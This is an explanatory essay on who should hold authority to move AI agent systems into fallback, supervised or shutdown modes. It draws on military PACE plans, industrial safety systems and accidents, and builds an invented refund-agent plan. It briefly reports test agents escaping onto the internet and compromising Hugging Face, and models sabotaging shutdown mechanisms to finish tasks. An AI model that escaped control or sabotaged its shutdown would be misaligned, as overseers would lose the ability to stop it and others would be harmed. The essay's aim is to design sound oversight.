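# Who should hold the authority to shift an AI agent system into degraded modes

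## Degraded modes and the four powers over them

An AI agent system is software in which an AI model acts on someone's behalf, for example by looking up records, sending messages, changing files or moving money. Organisations connect these systems to live accounts and often let them work for long stretches without a person checking each step. When a system does something wrong, or shows signs that it might be, someone or something must decide whether to restrict it, make it wait for human approval or stop it. An organisation can give that authority to automated monitors, the operators on duty or executives, or divide it among them.

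Lawmakers have been deciding since the nineteenth century who may halt a running machine, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces this history through escalators, chemical plants and railways. AI agents add a difficulty, because the people who notice a problem may not be those who run the system. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

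### The model and the program around it

NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". Working systems usually have many more parts. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) list planners, specialised agents, stores of memory, identity services, points where a person must approve something, and computers in several regions. An agent system therefore consists of the models and the programs, tools, accounts and permissions through which they act.

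When a company uses agents to issue refunds, its program sends the model a customer's complaint and a list of available tools, one of which pays refunds. The model replies with a structured request to refund a particular order by a particular amount. The program then calls the payment service, using the company's own account, and reports the result to the model, which may make another request. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code usually runs the tools, but Anthropic runs some, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, where a single request can set off several operations before any answer comes back.

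This division matters when somebody wants to stop the agents. When a model writes that it refuses to shut down, it has only produced text, as Perez points out, and the text has no effect unless a program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop it regardless of what the model writes. The company can revoke a credential (the password or digital key that lets the program use an account), close the account or cut the connection.

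Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The test situations were artificial, so the results don't show how often this would happen in real use. The sabotage worked because the programs around the models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Separating model from program therefore protects an organisation only if the agents cannot reach the control that halts the program.

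### Three kinds of degraded mode

A degraded mode is any planned state in which the agent system is allowed to do less than in normal operation. A crash also reduces what a system can do, but it is not a degraded mode because nobody chose which functions would remain.

In fallback mode, the agents keep working with fewer tools or permissions, or a simpler system replaces them. With read-only access, for example, the refund agents could still look up orders and answer questions, but the program would no longer have permission to pay anyone. *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework for agents (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), gives a hospital example. If a clinical support agent tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's list, the controls switch it to a restricted mode. It can still summarise charts it is authorised to use, but it can't run new queries or alter data.

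In supervised mode, each consequential action waits for a person's approval. NIST lists such approvals among its human oversight controls. In Khan and colleagues' framework, the reviewer sees the proposed action, the reasons for it and its projected effects, then approves, modifies or denies it. Their framework always requires this review for certain dangerous classes of action, and supervised mode temporarily extends it to all consequential actions. The refund agents would still read complaints and calculate amounts, but a member of staff would have to release each payment, so the work could go no faster than staff could review it.

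In shutdown mode, the agents take no further actions. The refund company might shut its agents down by revoking the credentials the program uses to access the payment service and its other tools.

Writers on agent governance often divide the range more finely. Khan and colleagues propose a ladder that runs from slowing down individual tool calls, through pausing the agent and isolating it from sensitive resources, to a kill switch that allows no recovery. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) names six interventions between allowing an action and denying it: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Most of these apply to a single step in an agent's work, so one payment may go to a person for review while the next goes straight through. A degraded mode applies to everything the agents attempt, including harmless actions,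 until somebody ends it. Somebody therefore needs the authority to impose it, and somebody needs the authority to lift it.

### Six places to halt a running system

Shutdown mode is hard to reach because an agent system runs in several places at once. Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt it. Different firms typically control these sites, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

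| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends the generation of new output | Programs may still carry out instructions already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The organisation that deploys the agents | Cuts the program's access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
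| The program's server | The deploying organisation or a cloud operator | Stops the program on that machine | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Stops the model from answering requests | The program keeps running, with its tool calls already sent |
| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds access to processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how owners run them |
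| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The order of the list is not a sequence for shutting a system down. The list is also not exhaustive, as Perez says. For example, the OpenAI agents of July 2026 communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. That repository was a seventh place where someone could have intervened.

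If the model provider stops answering the refund company's requests, the program is still running, and payments it has already sent to the payment service will go through. If the company blocks card refunds, a program with permission to issue store credit may issue that instead. Revoking every payment credential at once is more thorough, and it is probably the best single measure for this company, since the harm consists of payments and all of them pass through accounts the company controls. But no halt, wherever it is applied, recalls money already paid or a message already sent.

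Because control is divided, staff can revoke the company's own credentials and perhaps shut down its own server, but they cannot switch off the model's servers, which belong to the provider and also serve other customers. A plan for shutdown mode therefore has to list the sites it covers and explain how staff will reach any outside firm that controls one of them.

### When off is not safe

A system is in a safe state when people can leave it as it is without it causing further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act never defines the phrase. A system that is off may not be in a safe state, as a railway accident in Quebec shows.

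Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars on a downhill slope at Nantes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars and left the lead locomotive running. Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train. The engineer tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak.

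The lead locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. The foreman and the firefighters discussed the train's condition with a rail traffic controller and soon left. The engine had been powering the compressor that kept the air brakes charged. With the engine off, air leaked from the system at about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes, which respond to a drop in pressure. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic, just over seven miles away. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

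Shutting down the burning engine was a sensible response to the fire, but the engine was also helping to hold the train on the hill, and nobody at the scene acted on that. The shutdown was not the only cause of the accident. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing factors, and calculated that without the air brakes the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, possibly as many as 26. If the engineer had set enough of them, switching off the engine would have been harmless. Whether the shutdown was safe therefore depended on preparations made hours earlier. Regulators drew much the same lesson, since the Canadian and American orders that Perez describes concern how crews must secure a train once it has stopped.

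*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical machines, concludes that no response is safe in every case. A robot that is balancing or bearing a load can do harm if it stops at once, and it may be safer to move it in a controlled way to the position with the least risk. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants a country depends on for drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to regain capacity.

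For agents that work entirely in software, the danger in halting them usually comes from unfinished work. A halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions in transit, and a clean stop has to close each of them. One of the refund agents, for example, might have marked an order as settled without yet paying the customer. In a safe state for the refund system, no more money leaves, pending payments stay on hold, and staff have a record of every half-finished case. Cutting the power might stop the payments but destroy the record. Supervised mode could come closer to a safe state than a crude shutdown, provided the reviewers can tell a wrong refund from a right one.

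### Four powers, one switch

Perez describes authority to interrupt as a question of "who may stop what, under what conditions, and against whose objection", and treats the evidence that justifies a stop as a separate matter. Public discussion often reduces the subject to who holds the kill switch. Perez objects to that phrase because it presents stopping as mechanical and as a single act that turns a running machine into a stopped one. An organisation that runs agents can usefully separate four powers.

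Trigger authority is the power to move the system into a degraded mode. Veto authority is the power to block, delay or bypass such a move. Threshold authority is the power to set in advance the conditions for such a move, such as the number of refunds per minute at which payments stop. Restore authority is the power to return the system to a less restricted mode.

The passenger alarm on a train shows that different people can hold different powers over the same handle. On current carriages, Perez explains, pulling the handle while the train is standing at a platform applies the brakes. In a tunnel or on open track, it only alerts the driver, who may stop immediately or continue to a station so that people can get off safely. So a passenger has trigger authority at a platform but only the power to ask between stations. The people who wrote the rule separating the two cases exercised threshold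 authority years in advance.

Two refund companies might each say that the operator on duty holds the kill switch. At the first, the operator must telephone a director before revoking any credentials, which gives the director a veto and also blocks the operator if the director does not pick up. At the second, the operator may act at once but relies on an alarm that sounds only when refunds pass a daily total, so the finance department, which chose that total, has decided how much money can leave before the operator hears of it. Restore authority can undo either arrangement, because stopping the agents achieves little if a sales manager can switch them back on five minutes later. The law offers organisations little help here, since none of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service.

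### Monitors, operators and executives

The three candidate holders differ in what they can see, how fast they can act and what they answer for.

A monitor is an automated process that watches the agents and raises an alarm or changes the mode. It can be as simple as a counter that adds up refunds. Khan and colleagues propose "guardian agents" that run alongside the working agent. Some check each action against fixed rules, while others learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. They are separate so that oversight does not depend on what the working agent reports about itself. As an example of a target an organisation might set, Khan and colleagues suggest halting any unauthorised attempt to open patient records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability, but they report no system that meets it. A monitor that only raises an alarm holds none of the four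 powers. It gains trigger authority when people connect it to a control that changes the mode.

An operator is a person on duty who runs the agent system and can act on it directly. Operators can take account of things no designer thought to measure, such as a phone call from a puzzled customer, but they need time to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. An executive is a senior manager who answers for the organisation and is not on duty at the system. Executives can weigh a financial loss against a breach of contract or a danger to the public, and can commit the organisation to accepting the consequences, but they usually hear of a problem from somebody else and later than operators do. Outside parties, such as the model provider, have their own powers at the sites they control.

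Each holder can make a false trip, moving the system into a degraded mode when nothing is wrong, or a missed trip, failing to move it when something is wrong. An arrangement that makes one mistake rarer will often make the other more common, so comparing arrangements requires some idea of how much harm each mistake does.

In a hypothetical case, the refund company runs 300 agents, each making two 50-dollar refunds a minute. If a bad instruction makes every refund wrong, the company loses 30,000 dollars a minute until the payments stop. A false trip into shutdown mode costs it 20,000 dollars, compared with 500 dollars for a false trip into supervised mode.

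## Deciding in advance: military PACE plans

The refund company would lose 30,000 dollars a minute while its staff worked out who was allowed to stop the payments. It could settle this beforehand, much as armed forces decide in advance how to communicate if their radios fail. A PACE plan lists four means of communication in the order people will try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The US military developed the method, and civilian emergency services have since adopted it.

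### How planners write one

A PACE plan covers one mission or task and the parties who must talk to each other during it, so a unit may have several plans in force at once. In an example from *Signal Support to Operations* (2019), the U.S. Army's senior manual on communications, manoeuvre units begin on very high frequency radio, then try a tactical satellite, then a digital messaging system, and finally typed messages over long-range radio. Artillery units in the same operation begin with their fire-control computers, with voice radio as their second choice. Communications staff advise on what equipment is available, but they don't dictate the order.

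The manual sets five tests for a plan. It must be feasible, with enough working equipment for every step; acceptable, meaning that setting up a backup does not interfere with the operation; suitable, so that each backup can carry what the commander needs; distinguishable, so that no backup relies on the method that has just failed; and complete, listing both the methods and the trigger for each move between them. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies the same tests to civilian services and gives an example of the distinguishable test. A plan that lists email, Facebook and texting has only one level if all three use the same phone's data connection.

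A trigger is an agreed sign that it is time to move to the next means. All parties need to know it, because a satellite message is useless if the recipient is still waiting by the radio. The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025) shows how exact triggers can be. The card accompanies the institute's *Prologue*, a short story by James Torrence, who commands a US Army signal battalion, about an imaginary war in Lithuania. It is therefore one experienced officer's idea of a good plan, and no real division uses it. Stations check in every 15 minutes, and after two missed checks in a row they shift to the alternate and report the change. If they can't get a satellite connection for more than 45 minutes, they move to the contingency. After two failed attempts to authenticate, they go directly to the emergency means, skipping any levels in between.

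### A civilian plan, step by step

CISA describes how messages might travel at each level, and the State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning* provides a form for local agencies to record their plans. Suppose a county's emergency operations centre uses CISA's descriptions and this form to plan how it will send damage reports to a hospital.

The primary means is email, which can carry photographs and documents. If email fails, staff telephone the hospital, where somebody writes the report down and types it up. If the telephones fail too, the sender writes out the message and gives it to a second person to transmit, perhaps by radio. Someone at the other end writes it down and delivers it. The emergency means is a runner, who carries the paper. Each means is slower than the one before and usually carries less information. CISA therefore recommends standard forms for the later levels,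 because clarifying an unclear message could delay urgent action. The plan must also allow time to call in off-duty operators of the backup equipment.

On Indiana's form, the agency enters a provider and a contact for every level, then lists the people the operations centre will notify of a shift. The failure of the primary "may trigger" a move to the alternate, and its repair triggers a return. CISA asks agencies to work out "how and when" they will move once they have confirmed a failure. Neither document names the person who decides that email has failed. That hardly matters for email, because anyone who can't send a message will telephone instead.

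### Authority when the link is down

The gap matters more in a chain of command. If a battalion needed its brigade's permission to abandon a radio channel, it would have to ask over the channel that had failed. The people at the failed link must therefore be able to shift without asking. Their commander decides earlier, by approving a plan that contains the triggers. In the terms used for the refund company, the commander exercises threshold authority before the operation, and the radio operator holds trigger authority during it.

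Army doctrine mostly supports this reading but never states it in full. Under the U.S. Army's signal manual, the PACE plan goes in an annex to the operation order, and units are to rehearse it until everyone can carry it out. When an enemy jams a satellite radio, the operator may execute the PACE plan and report the jamming to higher headquarters. Network staff who suspect malicious software are to report it and continue by alternate or contingency means. But the manual's discussion of PACE planning does not specify who judges that a trigger has been met or who decides when to return to the primary means.

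The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its general doctrine on command, fills part of the gap. Subordinates who can't reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, but they must stay within the commander's stated intent and report when they can. When the link works and time permits, they report what they intend to do and proceed unless the commander forbids it. Commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves, and they remain responsible for what subordinates do with delegated authority. By the same principle, a refund director who approved a plan would be responsible for a false trip that an operator made under it.

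Doctrine also limits what operators may do without orders. Under the signal manual, they must never close down a radio network unless ordered to, partly because an enemy who has jammed a channel will listen to find out whether the jamming worked. Network staff should not reconfigure their systems in response to an attack unless the next higher headquarters directs it. An operator may therefore switch to another path without permission, but may not close a path that others use. This distinction matters for AI agents because most degraded modes remove capabilities.

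### How the plans fail

In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, ran a classified tabletop exercise in which more than 200 people from 70 government bodies and private operators talked through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025) draws on the exercise and later interviews to describe faults in the participants' PACE plans. It gives few figures, so it is better evidence of what kinds of fault exist than of how common each one is.

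Participants often overestimated their plans because their backups were less independent than they looked. Two telephone companies may run their circuits through the same cables. Satellite links depend on ground stations, electricity and, increasingly, cloud computing. Sledjeski and Bristow point to Hurricane Helene, which put 74% of the mobile phone sites in western North Carolina out of service in 2024. The state's backup radio network also had trouble, because debris kept crews from refuelling the generators at all of its towers.

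Many emergency managers and utilities also weren't sure that their printed contact lists were complete or current, and some no longer kept paper copies. Most participants admitted that their organisations rarely practised. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend short weekly drills on every shift and decision trees that managers authorise in advance. They also propose a trigger that doesn't need a working link. If staff receive no message from the control centre within a set number of hours, they carry out a predetermined action or send someone there for instructions.

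The Army has had the same trouble. In *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, Bradley and Almanza describe a 2024 desert exercise in which a network component failed at the headquarters of III Armored Corps, where both serve. For four days the corps could not reach its division by voice, data or any backup, although no real enemy was interfering. Bradley and Almanza blame plans that units treat as paperwork, backups that share one network, and too little practice in switching. A corps may also choose as its alternate a radio that its divisions have not yet received.

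### A four-level plan for the refund agents

The refund company could write its own PACE plan. In the version below, normal operation is the primary level, and 20 staff can each check one refund a minute. All the figures are invented.

| Level | Trigger | Holder | Time limit | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: normal operation | The alarm and the payment cut-off both pass a test at the start of the shift | Operator | One eight-hour shift | Any trigger below, or a new shift without a test |
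| Alternate: supervised mode | Refunds pass 45,000 dollars in a minute, more than 2% exceed what the customer paid, or the monitor sends no signal for two minutes | Monitor or an automatic timer; the operator on any suspicion | 15 minutes | The operator finds the cause and reviewers pass 50 refunds in a row; return to normal |
| Contingency: fallback mode, with read-only access | Reviewers reject 3 of any 20 refunds, or supervised mode runs out of time | Operator; the timer if the operator does nothing | Four hours, unless an executive extends it | The operator and a finance manager agree that they have fixed the cause; return to supervised mode |
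| Emergency: shutdown mode | The agents make a payment or change a record despite read-only access, the operator loses the controls, or fallback mode runs out of time | Operator; a named deputy at another site if the operator is out of reach; the timer if neither acts | 24 hours for an executive to choose between a restart and refunds by hand | Staff have settled every half-finished case and an executive approves; return to supervised mode |

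An executive approves all of these figures in advance, and the operator may skip levels. The monitor can impose supervised mode by itself because a false trip costs only 500 dollars, and 60 of them cost as much as one minute of wrong refunds. A false trip into shutdown mode costs 20,000 dollars, so a person normally makes that decision. The agents lose permissions whenever a time limit expires, so they cannot keep paying out money because an operator has fainted or an executive is on a flight.

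The time limit on supervised mode is short because the agents propose 600 refunds a minute and staff can check only 20. After 15 minutes, about 8,700 customers would be waiting. The limit also caps the loss. If every refund were wrong and the monitor reacted after one minute, the company would have lost 30,000 dollars by then. Reviewers who approved everything would let through another 1,000 dollars a minute, for a total of 45,000 by the end of the period. If the agents carried on unsupervised while the operator spent those 15 minutes trying to reach a director, the loss would be 450,000.

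The plan differs from Indiana's form in how it returns to normal. A repaired telephone line can go back into use as soon as someone can make a call on it, but agents that behave well for an hour with read-only access have shown nothing about how they will behave when they can pay people again. People must therefore find out what went wrong before they restore that permission.

### How far the analogy holds

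A PACE plan replaces a lost means of communication so that work can continue, whereas a degraded mode takes abilities away from agents that may appear to be working well. A radio operator who hears nothing has good reason to switch, but the refund operator has to interrupt a service that customers are using, on evidence that may be wrong.

One procedure on the Modern War Institute's sample card resembles a degraded mode much more closely. The fictional division receives targets from its allies through a shared data link. If shells land in unexpected places, or map coordinates drift by more than 100 metres, the division is to cut the link and go back to American targets passed by voice and on paper. Only the division commander or the executive officer can make that decision, and signal staff carry it out with an artillery officer present. Torrence doesn't explain this restriction there, but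 cutting the link could leave allied units without artillery support, which is a good reason to involve someone senior.

This and the Army's rule against closing a network without orders suggest that PACE is a strong precedent for letting a monitor or operator impose supervised mode, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. PACE is a weaker precedent for letting an operator shut everything down alone. The refund plan allows that because each minute of delay would cost money, but a company whose agents ran a hospital's medication orders might reasonably choose differently.

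The evidence is also less direct for agents. A unit can observe a missed radio check and act on it without knowing why the other station is silent, but misbehaviour by an agent usually has to be inferred. PACE users face a similar problem when an enemy jams them subtly. The U.S. Army's signal manual warns that everything may seem normal and that operators often assume their radio is broken. Suppose a bad instruction leads the refund agents to pay customers who don't qualify, always for the correct price of a real order. The monitor would miss the error because payments would stay at 30,000 dollars a minute, below the alarm, and no refund would exceed what the customer had paid. The customers would have little reason to complain.

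CISA's advice to move once a failure is confirmed would be too slow in such a case. Sledjeski and Bristow suggest that organisations also plan to change channels quietly when they only suspect an intruder, or when an outside event they agreed on beforehand occurs. The refund company could likewise enter supervised mode whenever its model provider announces a serious flaw. Unlike a radio unit, which needs the other party to switch too, the company can hold payments without the agents' cooperation.

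The levels may also share a cause of failure, as email and texting do on one phone. If the monitor uses the same AI model as the agents, one misleading passage in a customer's complaint could fool both. If the operator's screen runs in the same cloud account as the agents, a single outage could leave the operator unable to see the problem or stop it. Engineers of industrial shutdown systems calculate how much such shared causes weaken a backup, but the company can find the worst of them by listing what each level needs to work. It should keep at least one way of revoking the payment credentials that doesn't pass through its own cloud account, such as a phone call to the payment service, with the number and an agreed password kept on paper. Staff on every shift should practise making that call.

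## Automatic shutdown in industrial plants

In a chemical plant or refinery, the pressure in a vessel can rise to a dangerous level before anyone can telephone a manager. Many plants therefore leave the decision to stop to a safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and valves that automatically brings the process to a safe state and is separate from the plant's everyday controls. Engineers have detailed rules for setting, bypassing and resetting an SIS, and they can estimate how often it will fail.

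The rules are in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009) reproduces the first edition in full, and IEC (2016) has since published a second. According to its *Discipline guidance*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the standard as good practice when judging whether a plant complies with the law.

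### From sensor to valve

A vessel that can withstand 20 bar might normally run at 10. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a logic solver, which is a small computer or a set of relays. If the reading passes a fixed trip point, the logic solver cuts the current to a valve on the feed pipe. The valve then closes, and no more material enters the vessel.

Engineers work backwards from the pressure limit to find the trip point. If a vessel's limit is 20 bar, its pressure can rise by half a bar a second, and the valve takes four seconds to close, the pressure can rise another two bar after the trip. The trip point therefore can't be higher than 18 bar, and the engineers might choose 15 to allow for sensor error.

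The valve closes when it loses power. Current normally keeps compressed air pushing against a spring to hold the valve open. Without current, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve, so a severed cable or failed power supply has the same effect as a trip. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip", and HSE recommends it in guidance on control systems. It doesn't suit every hazard, because some reactions stay safe only while powered pumps deliver cooling water or inject a chemical that slows the reaction. In such cases, HSE counts the electricity and water supplies as part of the protective system.

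The guidance also advises engineers to measure a danger as directly as they can. In a stirred reactor, for example, a sensor that measures the force needed to turn the shaft will detect at once that the blades have fallen off, whereas a shaft-speed sensor will show nothing unusual.

The plant's ordinary control system also reads the pressure and adjusts the flow to keep it near 10 bar. IEC 61511 requires enough separation that a fault in this system cannot compromise the SIS. This separation matters because the ordinary controls often cause the emergency. If they have jammed the feed valve open, a trip that relied on the same valve would fail when it was needed.

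### One layer among several

The SIS is one of several protection layers. If the ordinary controls fail and pressure rises in a vessel, an alarm sounds and an operator tries to correct the problem. If the pressure keeps rising, the SIS trips. A purely mechanical relief valve may then vent the vessel. Beyond that, the plant relies on walls that contain spills, evacuation, and warnings to the public.

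The standard grades each automatic safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times more reliable, up to SIL 4, which fails less than once in 10,000 demands. SIL 4 is rare, and under the standard, engineers who find that a function requires it should consider redesigning the process instead.

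People are less reliable than this. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about once in ten demands. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim once in a hundred. These are planning figures, but they explain why plants with serious hazards rarely rely on an alarm alone.

If the ordinary controls fail to contain the pressure once a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails one time in a hundred, then the pressure gets past both the operator and the SIS about once in 1,000 years, provided their failures are independent. If the alarm and the SIS share a sensor, and faults in that sensor cause all the SIS's failures, then the alarm will be silent every time the SIS fails. The pressure then gets past both about once in 100 years, the same rate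 as with no operator.

### Who holds which power

The people who analyse the hazards before the plant starts up have the authority to set the shutdown thresholds. They work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They then write a specification that fixes the trip points, the safe state for each hazard, the time allowed for a response and the highest acceptable rate of false trips. They are mostly engineers, although the standard lets companies and national regulators assign the work. Anyone who later wants to change the safety instrumented system (SIS) must analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation, so a shift supervisor cannot raise a trip point on their own during a busy night.

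The logic solver has the authority to trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval, and operators also have the authority to trigger one. Unless the specification provides otherwise, the plant must have a manual stop, such as a push button, that acts on the valves without going through the logic solver. An operator who distrusts the readings can therefore stop the process even if the logic solver has frozen.

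Nobody on shift has general authority to override the automatic shutdown. The operators' screens must not allow changes to the software of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Technicians sometimes need to bypass part of the system, for example to test a sensor while the plant runs, but they need a key or password and often a written permit. Operators must be told, through an alarm or a procedure, that the protection is off. Derbyshire (2016) reports in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that the second edition also requires a time limit on each bypass and other protective measures while it lasts.

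After a trip, the process stays in its safe state until somebody resets the system. The specification must cover resetting and restarting, but the standard does not define who decides.

An operator can stop the process on a suspicion but needs a key to prevent the safety instrumented system (SIS) from stopping it. Executives influence an automatic shutdown only beforehand, when they decide how much the company will spend on reducing a risk.

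A company can also put a person in the logic solver's place. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accepts that an operator who responds to an alarm may form part of an SIS. The company must then include the operator's reliability in its calculations, as it would a sensor's or a valve's.

### How often a trip fails

A shutdown valve may sit still for years, and a sensor can stick at a normal reading without anyone noticing. Technicians find these hidden failures with proof tests, which check that every part still works. Let L be the rate at which one sensor suffers dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and T the time between tests.

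Just after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is zero. It then rises almost linearly to about LT just before the next test. Since the plant may need the sensor at any moment, the relevant figure is the average over the interval, which is LT/2.

A second sensor helps if either one can trip the system by itself, an arrangement called one-out-of-two voting. The system then fails only when both sensors have failed. The chance of that at time t after the test is (Lt)², which averages (LT)²/3 over the interval. In two-out-of-three voting, two sensors must agree before the system trips, so it fails once any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, each averaging (LT)²/3, for a total of (LT)². In two-out-of-two voting, both sensors must agree, so a single failure disables the system, and the average is LT, twice the LT/2 for a single sensor.

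Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same four formulas in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They assume that the sensors are identical and independent, that technicians test them at the same time, and that LT is well below one. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), from the Dutch society of engineers KIVI, gives equivalent expressions.

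If each sensor has a dangerous hidden failure once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year, the failure rate times the test interval (LT) is 0.02. A single sensor then has a 0.01 chance of not working when the plant needs it. One-out-of-two voting cuts the chance that the sensor group fails to about 0.00013, and two-out-of-three voting cuts it to 0.0004.

Those last two figures are too optimistic, because identical sensors often fail together. The same residue may clog all of them, or a technician may miscalibrate all three. Engineers call these common-cause failures and usually model them as one extra component whose failure disables every sensor. If 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause, that component fails at a rate of 0.1L, and its average probability of failure is 0.1 × LT/2, or 0.001.

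This term is larger than everything else combined. It brings the total to about 0.0011 for one-out-of-two voting and 0.0013 for two-out-of-three, so sensors that seemed good enough for SIL 3 qualify only for SIL 2. The second sensor makes the system about nine times more reliable, not 75 times as it first appeared. More sensors of the same kind would not reduce the 0.001. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with better sensors, common causes account for about 87% of the total.

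The 10% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates the share for different kinds of equipment from operating experience and provides checklists for adjusting it.

The probability that the whole safety function fails on demand is roughly the sum of the figures for the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. HSE warns that the valves and the devices that move them are often the least reliable part, so installing three voting sensors is a poor investment if the single valve they control tends to stick. Running the plant during repairs can also raise the probability of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pair of sensors with a 0.000026 chance of failing on demand. If the plant keeps running with both disconnected during a month-long repair, this adds about 0.0015, more than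 50 times the original figure.

### What voting does to false trips

A sensor can also fail by signalling danger when the pressure is normal. Designing a system to shut down when it loses power makes this more likely, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restart as consequences of false trips.

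Suppose that each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and that technicians take a day to repair it. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can cause a false trip, so false trips happen twice as often as with a single sensor. With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip occurs only if a second sensor gives a false signal before the first is repaired. Three sensors produce 0.3 false signals a year, and the chance that one of the other two follows within a day is about 0.2/365, so a false trip would occur about once in 6,000 years. If 10% of each sensor's false signals come from a common cause that affects all three together, the interval falls to about 100 years.

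| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed, if sensors are independent | The same, with a 10% common-cause share | Average time between false trips, if sensors are independent | The same, with a 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 years | 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 6,000 years | 100 years |
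| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 18,000 years | 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is nearly as dependable as one-out-of-two and causes far fewer false trips. One-out-of-two makes more sense where a false trip does little harm or a third sensor is expensive. Two-out-of-two is worse than a single sensor at catching real danger, so it suits cases where a false trip is the greater worry.

### Wrong, strong and silent: the Boeing 737 MAX

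In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) examine what happens when automation acts forcefully on false information. They build on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. They call automation wrong when its action would suit a different situation, strong when its designers have authorized it to act by itself, and silent when the people around it can't see what it is doing or will do next.

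Their main example is MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down if it rose too far. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of an aircraft that had been flying normally. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the model until Boeing had changed the software.

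Pilots had great difficulty overpowering MCAS. According to Dekker and Woods, it countered each correction a pilot made with one twice as strong in the opposite direction. It switched off after ten seconds but came on again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. The manuals did not mention it by name before the first crash, and an alert for disagreement between sensors did not work on 80% of the fleet. After the first crash, pilots received a procedure for bringing the nose back up by turning a wheel by hand. On the Ethiopian flight, the aircraft was diving too fast for the wheel to move the tail surface. The crew's only option was to switch the electric controls back on, which reactivated MCAS.

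Boeing had given the software trigger authority and left the pilots with a veto that did not work. IEC 61511 would have exposed part of the problem, because it counts the sensor as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS) and requires engineers to include sensor failures in their calculations. According to Dekker and Woods, Boeing's engineers regarded only the software as the system. They left MCAS out of the safety case, the formal argument that an aircraft is safe. Many people could therefore say afterwards that the automation had not failed, because the software did what its designers had specified.

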